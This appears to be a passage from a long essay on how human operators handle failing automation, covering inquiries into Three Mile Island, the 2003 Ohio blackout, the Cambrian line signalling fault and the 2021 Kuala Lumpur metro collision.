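At Three Mile Island, one automatic component failed unnoticed, and the operators then overrode the emergency pumps, which were responding correctly. If they had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been minor. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry of 1979, accepts this but rejects the view of other investigations that "operator error" was the fundamental cause, on the grounds that it leaves out what had confused the operators.

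A review for the NRC (1979) found that the operators' written procedures gave no help in diagnosing a failed relief valve and did not cover a level that rises while the pressure falls. They also gave no guidance on overriding emergency cooling that had started automatically. The review quotes a consultant's remark that nuclear plant procedures had "not progressed out of the stone age".

The valve light indicated to the operators that there was no leak, but the emergency pumps had started because the pressure was low, which is what a leak causes. To someone who believed the light and the level gauge, the pumps appeared to be malfunctioning.

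But that belief did not explain the low pressure, and the staff knew that something did not fit. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen a very high level together with low pressure. A better-trained crew could have inferred the leak from the instruments it had, but an indicator of the valve's actual position would have made that inference unnecessary.

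### The supervisor who arrived at 5:45

At about 5 a.m., an engineer phoned Brian Mehler at home. Mehler was due to supervise the day shift at the station's other reactor, and the plant normally called in a second supervisor after a shutdown. Seven weeks later he described that morning to investigators in the NRC's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979).

He arrived at about 5:45 and saw that the pressure was steady at roughly 900 pounds per square inch and the pressuriser level was off the top of its scale. He concluded that steam had formed in the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water out of the reactor. He had never seen this himself, but knew that it had happened to another shift.

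Mehler thought the pressure was not recovering because either the electric heaters in the pressuriser had failed or a valve was open. The heaters' circuit breakers often tripped, so a colleague checked them. They were all closed, which meant the heaters had power. Mehler then called up the drain-pipe temperatures on the computer. The pipe from the relief valve was about 26 degrees hotter than those from the two safety valves, so he told the shift foreman to close the block valve, and the pressure began to rise.

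The crew then told Mehler that they had already checked those temperatures and seen no difference. He later guessed that heat from the relief valve had spread through the shared discharge pipe to the other sensors. If he had heard about the earlier check first, he might have dropped the idea of an open valve, so not knowing all of the recent history may have helped him. Zewe's explanation that the heat was left over was reasonable soon after the valve had opened, but became less so as time passed. Mehler first saw the reading after nearly two hours and had no earlier explanation to defend.

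The same gap also led Mehler to underestimate the leak. He thought the valve was "weeping", or leaking slightly, when it had been wide open since the first seconds of the accident. He had not looked at how much water was entering or leaving the reactor. He also did not know that the safety disc on the relief valve's drain tank had burst at 4:15, and the sump readings were on a panel behind the main console. He therefore had little reason to suspect how much water was gone. Nobody restored full emergency cooling for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. Meanwhile, Mehler and a colleague were preparing to enter the reactor building and vent the steam by hand, but radiation alarms stopped them at about 6:45.

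Mehler may not have been the reason the operators closed the valve. Frederick testified that an incoming shift supervisor suggested it, but also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, recalled asking about the block valve in a conference call shortly after six. Mehler said he had been on site for only about 15 minutes when the pressure began to rise, which does not fit an arrival at 5:45 and a closure at 6:22.

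Even if Mehler deserves the credit, arriving late is not enough to find a fault. Kunder also arrived late, an hour before Mehler, and noticed the same strange combination of readings, but he did not trace it to the valve. Unlike the captain of Air France 447, Mehler was dealing with a roughly steady process and had time to test two explanations.

### Milford Haven, 1994

A misleading valve indication and a flood of alarms also preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant that morning. The control system showed an outlet valve on one vessel as open when it was shut, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in and could not leave. They overflowed into the waste-gas pipework, which broke and released a cloud that exploded.

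According to the UK Health and Safety Executive's widely quoted count, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every two or three seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, and an alarm about the overflowing liquid looks much like the rest. An alarm flood at least makes it obvious that something is wrong, unlike in Ohio in 2003, when the alarms stopped altogether.

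### Changes to displays, alarms and operators' powers

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required control rooms to have a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. Zewe's crew was misled because it lacked this indication. Position sensors can also fail, however, and the rule does not cover all the other valves in a plant.

The NRC also required a safety parameter display, which brings together the few readings that show whether a reactor is in a safe condition. According to the NRC's *Task I.D Control Room Design*, its staff considered the display too important to wait for other control room improvements. But when the staff evaluated the displays at 57 reactor units, a large percentage of the designs did not meet the requirements. The NRC circulated these findings in 1989, ten years after the accident. They are evidence of slow compliance, but they don't measure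 how much a good display helps a crew.

Another response was to limit what operators can do. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) reports a tendency since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to automate more and to give operators fewer ways to stop automatic safety functions. Under international guidance, these functions should handle foreseen events without help for the first 30 minutes, so that operators can follow what is happening before they act. At a Swedish plant that the researchers visited, operators could not intervene in most safety functions.

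Such a rule would have kept Frederick from cutting the flow at Three Mile Island. Lackman and Söderlund warn that the rule can also erode the skills operators need when automation fails, and they cite the Forsmark plant in Sweden as an example. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the plant damaged its backup power supplies, and two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to connect. Signals from the reactor's sensors stopped reaching the control room, so the operators could not see whether the control rods were in place. They connected the two generators by hand after 22 minutes and got their readings back.

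Forsmark is weak evidence against locking operators out, because the operators there started equipment that automation had failed to start, whereas those at Three Mile Island stopped equipment that was working. A plant can let operators start equipment but restrict them from stopping it. A strict lock is harder to defend when an automatic system acts when it should not, because the operators could not stop it. Lackman and Söderlund also picked their two cases because people had saved the situation, so the cases are not evidence of how often intervention helps.

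The main changes to alarms came from industry bodies. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation issued its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. Companies that follow either document justify each alarm, rank alarms by urgency and measure how many their operators receive.

Accident records give little sign that control rooms stopped being a problem. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* examined 325 industrial accidents up to 2012 involving the information-processing part of an automated system, which includes the people supervising it. Operators' monitoring errors were a more common direct cause than failed components. This part of the system failed in 275 of the accidents, and the human-machine interface played a role in 41% of those. More than half of the accidents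 happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart.

The average number of these accidents per year tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012, but the ministry suggests that wider use of centralised automation might explain the increase. Its figures do not separate plants that had improved their alarms from those that had not, so they cannot show whether the alarm standards prevented accidents.

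## Ohio 2003 and the Cambrian line 2017: failures that no one was told about

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran their high-voltage grid for 88 minutes after its alarms stopped working before any of them reported the failure. Until then, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Soon after 4 p.m. the grid collapsed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

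When an automated system fails silently, people become the fallback controllers without knowing it. FirstEnergy's alarm software continuously selected which of the many changing readings needed a person's attention, though it did not operate the grid. When the software stopped, the operators had to select those readings themselves, but they kept waiting for alarms.

### FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls

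The control room used an energy management system, a set of computers that collects readings from power stations and substations and lets operators switch equipment remotely. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two kinds of alarm. A status alarm means a device has changed state, for instance that a circuit breaker has opened and disconnected a line. A limit alarm means a reading, such as the voltage on a line, has left its safe range.

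The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. FirstEnergy later concluded that the alarm program had stalled while processing one event. New readings queued behind that event until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. The bug lay somewhere in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004).

The rest of the system generally kept working, collecting correct readings and passing them on to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known about the stall, they could have paged through the displays and checked the readings themselves, though this is slow and tiring. An alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not.

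At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. The pens on the paper charts drew straight lines at the last valid reading. Somebody used the word "flatlining" in a recorded conversation at 15:01, but the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the charts.

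Each server failure automatically paged the company's computer staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every expected program was running, and believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The computer staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and the investigators found no indication that the staff had told the operators about the server failures. FirstEnergy said its computer staff first learned of the alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them "I think we've got something seriously sick".

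One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written that entry afterwards, and nothing indicates that anyone else heard about the loss. Restoring the alarms turned out to require a complete shutdown and restart of the system. The staff considered this after 15:42 but decided against it because the operators would have had even less information during the restart. FirstEnergy restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

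### The telephone calls

When equipment on a power line detects a fault, it automatically disconnects the line. Engineers call this a trip. The current then shifts to other lines. Three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines tripped and stayed out of service that afternoon, each because it had touched an overgrown tree. None was above its emergency rating, the load it can carry for a limited time.

| Time | Event on the grid | Calls to the control room |
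|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | Neighbouring company calls at 14:32 and 15:19 |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its emergency rating | None about this line |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% | Power stations call from 15:35, the regional coordinator at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips at 93% and stays out | Neighbouring company calls at 15:45 |
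| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips | The cascade begins |

The neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), managed one end of the Star–South Canton line. AEP phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about the trip, but FirstEnergy had seen nothing at its end. FirstEnergy's staff discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. At 15:19 AEP phoned again to say that its equipment showed the line had tripped. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its equipment's record, which was correct, as a "fluke".

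At 15:35, power stations began phoning FirstEnergy's operators. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and said "I know something ain't right". FirstEnergy's operators began to agree, but one thought the trouble must be in the local distribution network or "somebody else's problem", because his own screens showed no sign of it.

His reasoning would have been sound if the alarms had been working, since a tripped line would have set one off. But the operators had some reason to doubt the alarms. One experienced staff member told investigators that it was not unusual for them to fail, sometimes completely. Callers had also mentioned dead remote terminals from 14:19 on.

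Outside reports could be wrong too. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line. The operator's screen showed that this line was still carrying power, and in this case the screen was right. The crew had confused it with the nearby Hanna–Juniper line.

The clues also reached different people, who rarely passed them on. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those who handled the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. They had no wall map of the grid that might have made a missing line stand out.

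The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator for FirstEnergy's grid, should have provided a second check, but its own monitoring had also failed silently. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a consistent model of the grid so that other software can test what would happen if another line failed. Shortly after noon, an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger that ran it every five minutes so he could fix an error. He fixed the error but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

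Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the program then could not reach a solution because its model included a line in southern Ohio that had tripped at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, and the program did not solve again until about 15:41. MISO's computers had also received the signal that Harding–Chamberlin was disconnected, but displayed it as a change in circuit breakers without naming the line. MISO did not discover that Harding–Chamberlin had tripped until it reviewed its records that evening.

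### From three lines to 50 million people

Each trip pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 15:39, two minutes before the third line went out of service for good, the lower-voltage 138,000-volt network began to fail as well. Its overloaded wires heated up, sagged and touched objects below them. Sixteen of its lines eventually tripped, and by about 16:05 the Sammis–Star line was carrying more than 120% of its rating.

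It tripped without touching anything. Its protective relay, the device that detects faults, divides the voltage by the current to get the line's apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z becomes small. An overload on a weak grid can have the same effect. With voltage at 91% of normal and current at 120% of the rating, Z is about three quarters of its value at normal voltage and rated current. At 16:05:57 the relay disconnected the line as if there were a short circuit.

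Relays then disconnected other lines too, as power surged across the region along new paths. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, most of them in the last few minutes. Nobody can stop a cascade by hand once it has begun. In parts of the United States, power did not return for four days.

### Whether alarms would have been enough

With working alarms, the operators would have known about Harding–Chamberlin an hour before Sammis–Star tripped. The grid was then outside its limits, because losing one more line or power station could have overloaded it. The industry's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load at three o'clock.

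It is much less certain that the operators would have done this. They did not routinely run the analysis that would have shown how vulnerable the grid was. They had learned on the job, without simulator training for emergencies. They could also disconnect few customers remotely. By 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but in the remaining 20 minutes FirstEnergy neither declared an emergency nor began disconnecting customers. At 15:56 its staff still thought AEP must have lost some major equipment.

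The silent failure deprived the operators of about 40 minutes of warning, which they might not have used well. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. This is fair as a judgement of responsibility, since somebody chose to run a control room whose alarms could stop unnoticed, but it does little to explain what an operator at the desk could have known at 15:05.

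FirstEnergy installed fixes from the system's manufacturer, General Electric, and brought forward its plans to replace the system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. The task force's first priority was to make compliance with the grid's reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them.

### Speed limits on the Cambrian line

FirstEnergy's alarms stopped, but its displays still showed mostly correct readings. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, on the night of 19 October 2017, the control room's display was wrong. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructs the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

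The line has had in-cab signalling instead of trackside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre, located at the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train permission to travel along a certain stretch, together with the maximum speed. The driver sees both on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train supervises its speed automatically.

Some of these speeds are standing restrictions. Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force in October 2017, all near level crossings where people could not see far enough along the track to cross safely if trains ran at normal speed. Someone who can see 100 metres along the track, for example, has 12 seconds of warning if a train is travelling at 30 km/h, but 4.5 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

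Signallers typed temporary restrictions into a separate computer, which kept a copy and passed them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre held its permanent data, such as the track layout and permanent speed limits, in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart. It held the temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart erases, so the separate computer had to send them again after every restart.

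### The restart and the green flags

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a piece of track that it had already given up and the system had allocated to another train. The radio block centre's software was designed to restart when it detected such a conflict. This happened 10 to 12 times a year, and the signallers followed their usual procedure, which required them to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list and then click a button to let trains run again.

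The screen marked each restriction with flags, which were green if the restriction was in force and red if there was an error. All the flags were green and the button was active, so the signallers resumed normal working at about 23:19. But the radio block centre had no temporary restrictions.

The computer that stored the restrictions ran several programs at once. One exchanged data with the radio block centre, another with the signallers' screen, and a third carried information between them. The third program had stopped, and nothing was checking it. The other two still checked their connections every half second and found no fault, because those connections were working.

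That program sent the screen an update only when something had changed. Once it stopped, the screen received no updates and kept showing the flags from before the restart. The same program should have sent the restrictions back to the radio block centre, so a single fault caused the loss of the restrictions and kept the screen from showing it.

The probable cause was a corrupted entry in the database of restrictions. Tests on a replica system showed that such an entry could stop the program when a standby computer took over and tried to read it. The program could have been stopped for days without affecting any train, because the radio block centre still had its own copy of the restrictions. The previous restart, on 27 September, had worked. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs while trying to get trains running normally again.

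The failure produced two faint signs. After a normal restart, the flags turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time. This time they would have come back together, already green, but the signallers were not required to watch them load. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the training nor the manual explained what the message meant.

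### A safety check that shared the fault

The European specification allowed about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or roughly 114,000 years. The computer that stored the restrictions was not built to that standard, so the manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' comparison as an added check to make the system safe enough.

A second check multiplies safety only when it is independent of the first. If, for illustration, a computer fails to load the restrictions once in 1,000 restarts, and an independent check misses that error once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million restarts. But if one fault defeats both, they fail together once in 1,000 restarts, and the second check adds no protection. At Machynlleth, the signallers' screen would match the printed list even when the restrictions had not loaded, however carefully they compared the two.

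Nobody had written down that the screen needed its own route to the radio block centre's data. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software, probably without knowing that the routes had to be separate. An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence that somebody had fully assessed the original French version. It closed the question after receiving a review by SNCF, the French railway.

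That review came before the French project was finished. The project's engineers later moved the temporary restrictions into non-volatile memory because the French signallers had no terminal of their own on which to confirm them after a restart, and the change also happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers there checked the screen.

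### Four drivers

The first train of 20 October left at 07:17. The first three trains ran without the temporary restrictions, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 the fourth train, approaching a level crossing, passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. There was no accident, and the driver then reported that the cab display was wrong.

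At 10:11 a technician restarted the radio block centre, but the restrictions did not load. Staff then ran the railway in degraded mode, giving drivers spoken and written instructions, and tried other repairs before clearing the database and typing in all the restrictions again. They used a test train to confirm that the restrictions appeared in the cab, and normal working resumed at 15:50. Several people at the control centre had looked at the screen during the day and confirmed that the flags were green, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

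From 07:17 until the fourth driver's report, only the drivers could apply the missing restrictions, and nobody had told them so. They were supposed to know the restrictions from weekly printed notices and report any that the display left out. On most British railways, signs beside the track and magnets that set off a warning in the cab also remind drivers of restrictions. On the Cambrian line the display replaced the signs, so when it was wrong, drivers had only their memory and the notices.

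This was a weak fallback because the driver had to notice that a restriction was missing while the display showed an ordinary speed in its place. Temporary restrictions also end, so a driver who remembered one might reasonably think it had been withdrawn. The restriction near Llanaber dated from 2014, although such restrictions do not normally last more than six months. The display had also been right every day for years, so drivers had little need to remember the limits in the notices.

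RAIB considers that trust in the cab display may override what drivers recall from the notices. It did not establish whether the first three drivers had forgotten the restrictions or had noticed they were missing from the display and said nothing. At many of the seven places, station stops or permanent limits already kept trains slow, so their absence was less noticeable. RAIB praised prompt reporting by drivers but made no recommendation about their use of the notices, because the signalling system was supposed to be safe without drivers relying on them.

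### Non-volatile memory and the regulator's decision

The control centre first responded by having staff enter all the restrictions by hand after every restart and send out a test train. It later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart, after which staff checked the restrictions in a separate data log. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

These measures still depended on people, and RAIB asked the manufacturer, by then part of Hitachi, for a technical solution. Hitachi moved the temporary restrictions into non-volatile memory in the radio block centre, so they survive a restart. Network Rail, which owns the line, has used the new arrangement since May 2022. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, closed the recommendation by letter in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024).

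The letter reports that tests had shown the 2017 failure could no longer happen, but it puts more weight on whether the developers had followed the standards for safety software, because conventional testing cannot guarantee that software will always work. This is reasonable, but the original system had also gone through formal approval under earlier versions of those standards. The repair's simplicity is stronger evidence for it, since the radio block centre no longer needs another computer to restore data it has lost.

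The regulator also closed a recommendation that the industry should learn more from software failures. The main result was an online library of case studies, mostly from outside the railways. The letter contains no evidence of whether engineers have used it.

High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel, has another solution, described in its operator's response attached to Stewart's letter. Its restrictions are stored in the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. If the signallers' system restarts, it takes its information from the interlocking. If the interlocking itself restarts, it automatically applies all the protections that signallers can set remotely in its area. Trains may be held up unnecessarily, but staff have to remove unneeded restrictions rather than notice missing ones.

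### No alarm and a false green flag

Both control rooms depended on equipment that reported changes, so a stopped program looked much like a period with no changes to report. In Ohio, staff heard no alarms and wrongly inferred that nothing was wrong, whereas at Machynlleth the screen itself falsely indicated this because the flags stayed green.

A false confirmation is harder to detect than a missing alarm. A FirstEnergy operator who doubted the alarms could have checked the state of the circuit breakers and found the missing lines, as one eventually did after AEP's call at 15:45. At Machynlleth, the signallers would have learned nothing by looking at the flags again. Trying to add or change a restriction would have produced an error message, but they did not normally need to do that after a restart. The other evidence was in the cabs, the data log and the radio block centre's empty memory.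 This may be why the Welsh failure lasted nearly 11 hours, but it also happened overnight, when no trains ran for most of that time.

The outsiders' reports also had different effects. AEP's calls described one event on one line, which FirstEnergy could dismiss as somebody else's faulty equipment. The Welsh driver reported that the display was wrong, and a technician could check that against what the system was sending to trains. FirstEnergy's callers did not know that its alarms had failed, so none of them could have reported the failure.

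Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, wrote in a statement published by RAIB that digital railways need to detect when they have failed and report it to the signallers. This is close to Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems should "fail obviously", but both cases show why that is difficult to achieve. FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed that the alarm program was running, and the Welsh computers' checks showed that their connections were working. Both results were correct, but neither check tested whether the system was doing its job. To test that, FirstEnergy would have needed something like a regular test alarm that had to reach an operator's desk. The equivalent on the Cambrian line was a train sent out to see whether the speed limits appeared in the cab.

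## Kuala Lumpur 2021: a temporary driver on a driverless railway

On the evening of 24 May 2021, both control computers on an empty metro train in Kuala Lumpur failed. The train was designed to stop if this happened, and it did so in a tunnel. Unlike the failures in Ohio and Wales, this one was obvious at once, and the control centre knew roughly where the train was. A person then had to drive it out, and about 20 minutes after it stopped, the train he was driving collided head-on with one carrying 213 passengers.

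The man was a hostler, a member of staff who boards a driverless train when someone has to move it by hand. Unlike pilots and plant operators, who are present when their automation fails, a hostler arrives afterwards and, before taking over, has to find out what the train was doing.

### How the line keeps trains apart

Trains on the Kelana Jaya line, which Prasarana owns and Rapid Rail operates, normally run without drivers. Each train has two on-board computers, one a standby. The working computer keeps reporting the train's position, and the signalling system uses these reports to decide how far the train behind may go. That train's computer then drives it no further than this limit. The system determines each train's direction from its successive positions, so nobody has to enter it.

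If both computers stop communicating, the train brakes to a halt, which Malaysian officials call a time-out. This fail-safe response leaves the train in a safe condition, but only while it stands still and other trains keep away. Once a hostler moves it, the last position the system received is out of date.

### The evening of 24 May

*Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the official findings. The first computer on train 40 failed at 18:26. Staff took the passengers off and sent the empty train south towards its depot on the second computer. At 20:13 that computer failed too, and the train stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The hostler's job was to reset both computers and drive south to a point near Dang Wangi, the station after Kampung Baru, where the train could return to automatic operation.

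Train 81 was behind the hostler's train on the same track, at KLCC. The control centre held train 81 there with a manual route reservation, which keeps automatic trains out of a stretch of track. The hostler drove north, back towards KLCC, instead of south. The control centre then lifted the reservation too early, and train 81 set off automatically towards him.

The sources disagree about several times. WapCar, a motoring website, puts the first computer failure at 18:42. In the ministry's first account, which the New Straits Times reported the next day, train 40 was still running automatically at 20:21 and train 81 left KLCC at 20:24. That leaves only three minutes for the hostler to get to work and for someone to conclude that he had cleared the track. The time given later, 20:13, leaves 11 minutes, which fits better with the Malay Mail's report that train 81 waited about ten.

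The ministry timed the collision at 20:33, while *Going Off The Rails*, by the lawyers Suhaimi and Yong (2021), puts it at around 20:45. Even by the ministry's time, train 81 had not reached the next station after nine minutes. The published accounts do not explain whether it left later than 20:24 or was delayed in the tunnel.

The usual casualty count is 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, which together account for every passenger on board. Mohsen counts 64 people taken to hospital, six of whom needed intensive care.

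### What people had to supply by radio

| Fact | In automatic operation | After both computers had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Position of train 40 | Its computer reports it | The hostler reads a track section number from a marker and radios it in |
| Direction | Follows from successive positions | Follows from two successive section numbers |
| Whether the section ahead is clear | The system compares the positions of all trains | The controller works it out from the hostler's reports |
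| Permission to move | The system sets a limit for each train | The controller instructs the hostler, and keeps or lifts the reservation that holds train 81 |

The last two rows depend on the first two, and the hostler did not report any section numbers. Wee Ka Siong, the transport minister, said that reporting them would have shown the control centre exactly where the train was and which way it was heading, and that the control centre should have asked for them.

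Suppose the section numbers rise towards the south and each section is 100 metres long. A report of "section 214" gives the train's position but not its direction. If the next report is 213 instead of 215, the train is going the wrong way. At 20 km/h a train crosses such a section in 18 seconds, so the second report would have revealed the mistake within a minute.

Without reports, the control centre's knowledge gets steadily worse. If a train was at position x₀ when someone last confirmed it, and has since moved at no more than speed v for a time t, it can be anywhere between

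x₀ − vt and x₀ + vt

At 20 km/h, this range grows by 333 metres a minute at each end. After three minutes without a report, the train could be up to a kilometre north or south of where it stopped. Knowing its direction rules out half of the range. In Kuala Lumpur, the important half was towards train 81.

The section numbers could also have helped the hostler work out his direction, since a tunnel offers few other clues and he had not been driving when the train stopped. But Wee said that conditions in the tunnel may have kept him from identifying the numbers. In that case, he should have reported this, and the control centre should have kept the reservation in place.

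It is less clear what the control centre believed when it released train 81. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021), train 81 received inaccurate information that train 40 had departed. A report by the news agency Bernama, carried in the Selangor Journal, says train 81 left without accurate confirmation that train 40 was back in automatic operation. These accounts suggest different failures, a false message and a missing one, but they may both be right. Train 40 probably had departed from the place where it stopped, so a message that it had "left" would have been true but would still have misled a controller who assumed that it was going south.

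Confirmation that train 40 was back in automatic operation would have been much safer to rely on, because its computer would have been reporting its position again and the system could have kept the two trains apart regardless of what anyone believed. The reservation was a standing restriction, like the speed limits that a computer lost on the Cambrian line, but here staff withdrew it deliberately.

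### From one driver's mistake to 23 recommendations

The day after the collision, Wee attributed it to human error by the hostler, citing a preliminary report by the regulator, the Land Public Transport Agency. The Daily Express's *LRT collision a result of driver negligence, train driven in wrong direction* quotes him as blaming "the hostler's negligence". A day later, according to The Star's *Dr Wee* (2021), he called the human factor "merely a single facet" of the investigation.

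The ministry set up a nine-member committee under its own secretary-general, Isham Ishak, and gave it 14 days. The Sun (2021) reported that the committee reviewed the operating procedures, security camera recordings, staff interviews and technical discussions with suppliers. It found that both the hostler and the controller had missed critical procedures, and that poor communication between them had contributed. Isham said that there should have been a checklist. He also said that on-board computers seldom fail, so staff rarely get to practise responding to a failure.

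The committee's version explains the collision better than the first account. If the control centre had kept the reservation in place, the hostler's wrong turn would have brought him back to a train standing at a station, and he would have had a better chance of seeing it and stopping. Instead, a second mistake, in the control centre, sent a moving train into the tunnel towards him.

Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) lists the main recommendations. Five were due within three months, 11 within three to six months, and seven would take longer. The short-term recommendations included a second hostler for manual driving in tunnels, powerful torches, checklists for hostlers and controllers, and audits of the track markers. Later ones covered the radio system, procedures for degraded and emergency operation, regular staff recertification, and better electronic tracking of trains that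 have timed out.

The committee's full report does not appear to be public. WapCar wrote that the ministry had released it, but in *PN must explain what actually caused the LRT accident* (2021), Anthony Loke, a member of parliament, describes only a media statement and slides. He complained that these did not explain why staff had neglected the procedures, or address their training and fatigue or the tunnel's lighting and signs. No expert from the committee attended the press conference. Rosli Azad Khan, a transport consultant, asked in Free Malaysia Today's *Report on LRT crash not deep enough, says expert* (2021) which procedures staff had ignored and why the control centre could not tell that the trains were on a collision course.

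The committee published no transcript or minute-by-minute record, unlike the American and British inquiries into the earlier accidents. The public learned its findings from a minister whose government owned the railway, so the account of what the hostler and controller told each other depends on the accuracy of his summary. An injured passenger's lawsuit against Prasarana and Rapid Rail may produce more evidence. It is due for trial in January 2028, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trial of LRT crash victim’s suit against Prasarana fixed for 2028* (2024).

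In April 2026 the regulator upheld a RM100,000 fine against Rapid Rail, this time citing poor maintenance. Bernama's *Rapid Rail Fined RM100,000 For Failing To Ensure Track Safety* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that shortcomings had resulted in the "limb rail being unreadable in both directions". The statement does not define "limb rail". If it means the numbered track markers, the hostler may have been unable to make the reports that the minister faulted him for omitting.

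That seems to contradict the committee's finding that the maintenance was in order. But Isham's remarks, as Free Malaysia Today and Mohsen quote them, were about the trains. The committee also recommended audits of the track markers, so it may already have had doubts about the markers in 2021.

### Shanghai, Wenzhou and London

Before Kuala Lumpur, voice messages had also failed to replace automatic position reports in Shanghai. In September 2011, a signalling failure on Line 10 of the metro left dispatchers directing trains by telephone, and one train ran into the back of another. According to press reports of the official findings, a dispatcher had authorised the movement without finding out where the trains on that stretch were, and station staff had agreed to it without making sure the track was clear.

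Staff in both Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur sent a train into a stretch of track without knowing where the train already on it was. Direction was also a problem in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shanghai, where both trains were going the same way. Another difference is that the Kuala Lumpur control centre had located train 40 when it stopped, and lost track of it only after the hostler began to drive.

Two months before the Shanghai collision, 40 people died near Wenzhou when one high-speed train struck another from behind at 99 km/h. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) summarises the investigations. After severe lightning, the equipment that detects trains through the rails could no longer show whether a section was occupied. Staff warned the driver of the first train that it might brake automatically there, and told him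 to restart it if it did. The train stopped, and he could not restart it. He tried to call the dispatcher and the station, and they tried to call him, but none of the calls got through, and the second train left as normal.

At Wenzhou, people tried to report by voice and failed, whereas in Kuala Lumpur the hostler did not report his position at all. In both cases, the person who could release the following train had no confirmed position for the one ahead. If the rule had been to hold a train until the position of the one ahead was reported, both following trains would have stayed where they were.

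In a 2009 derailment on London's Docklands Light Railway, the missing fact was how the points (the movable rails at a junction) were set. A faulty sensor had stopped an automatic train, and a controller asked the member of staff on board to drive it by hand. The controller checked the points and believed they were correct, but they were set for another route. A trackside indicator that should have confirmed their position was unlit, and the person driving did not notice. The controller realised the mistake when another train, still running automatically, requested a route over the same points. He radioed an order to stop just as the first train derailed. Knowing the train's position and direction would not have prevented this derailment.

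### Position reports, read-back and a blocked section

The first safeguard is to confirm a train's position before it moves and again soon after it starts. The second check is more useful for detecting a wrong direction, because a hostler can correctly report where a stationary train is and then drive it the wrong way.

In read-back, the person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the person who gave it listens for mistakes, such as one station's name misheard as another. But a hostler who had understood "drive south to Dang Wangi" and repeated it correctly could still have set off north, and only the section numbers could confirm that he was following the instruction. The published summaries of the recommendations call for a better communication plan but don't mention read-back.

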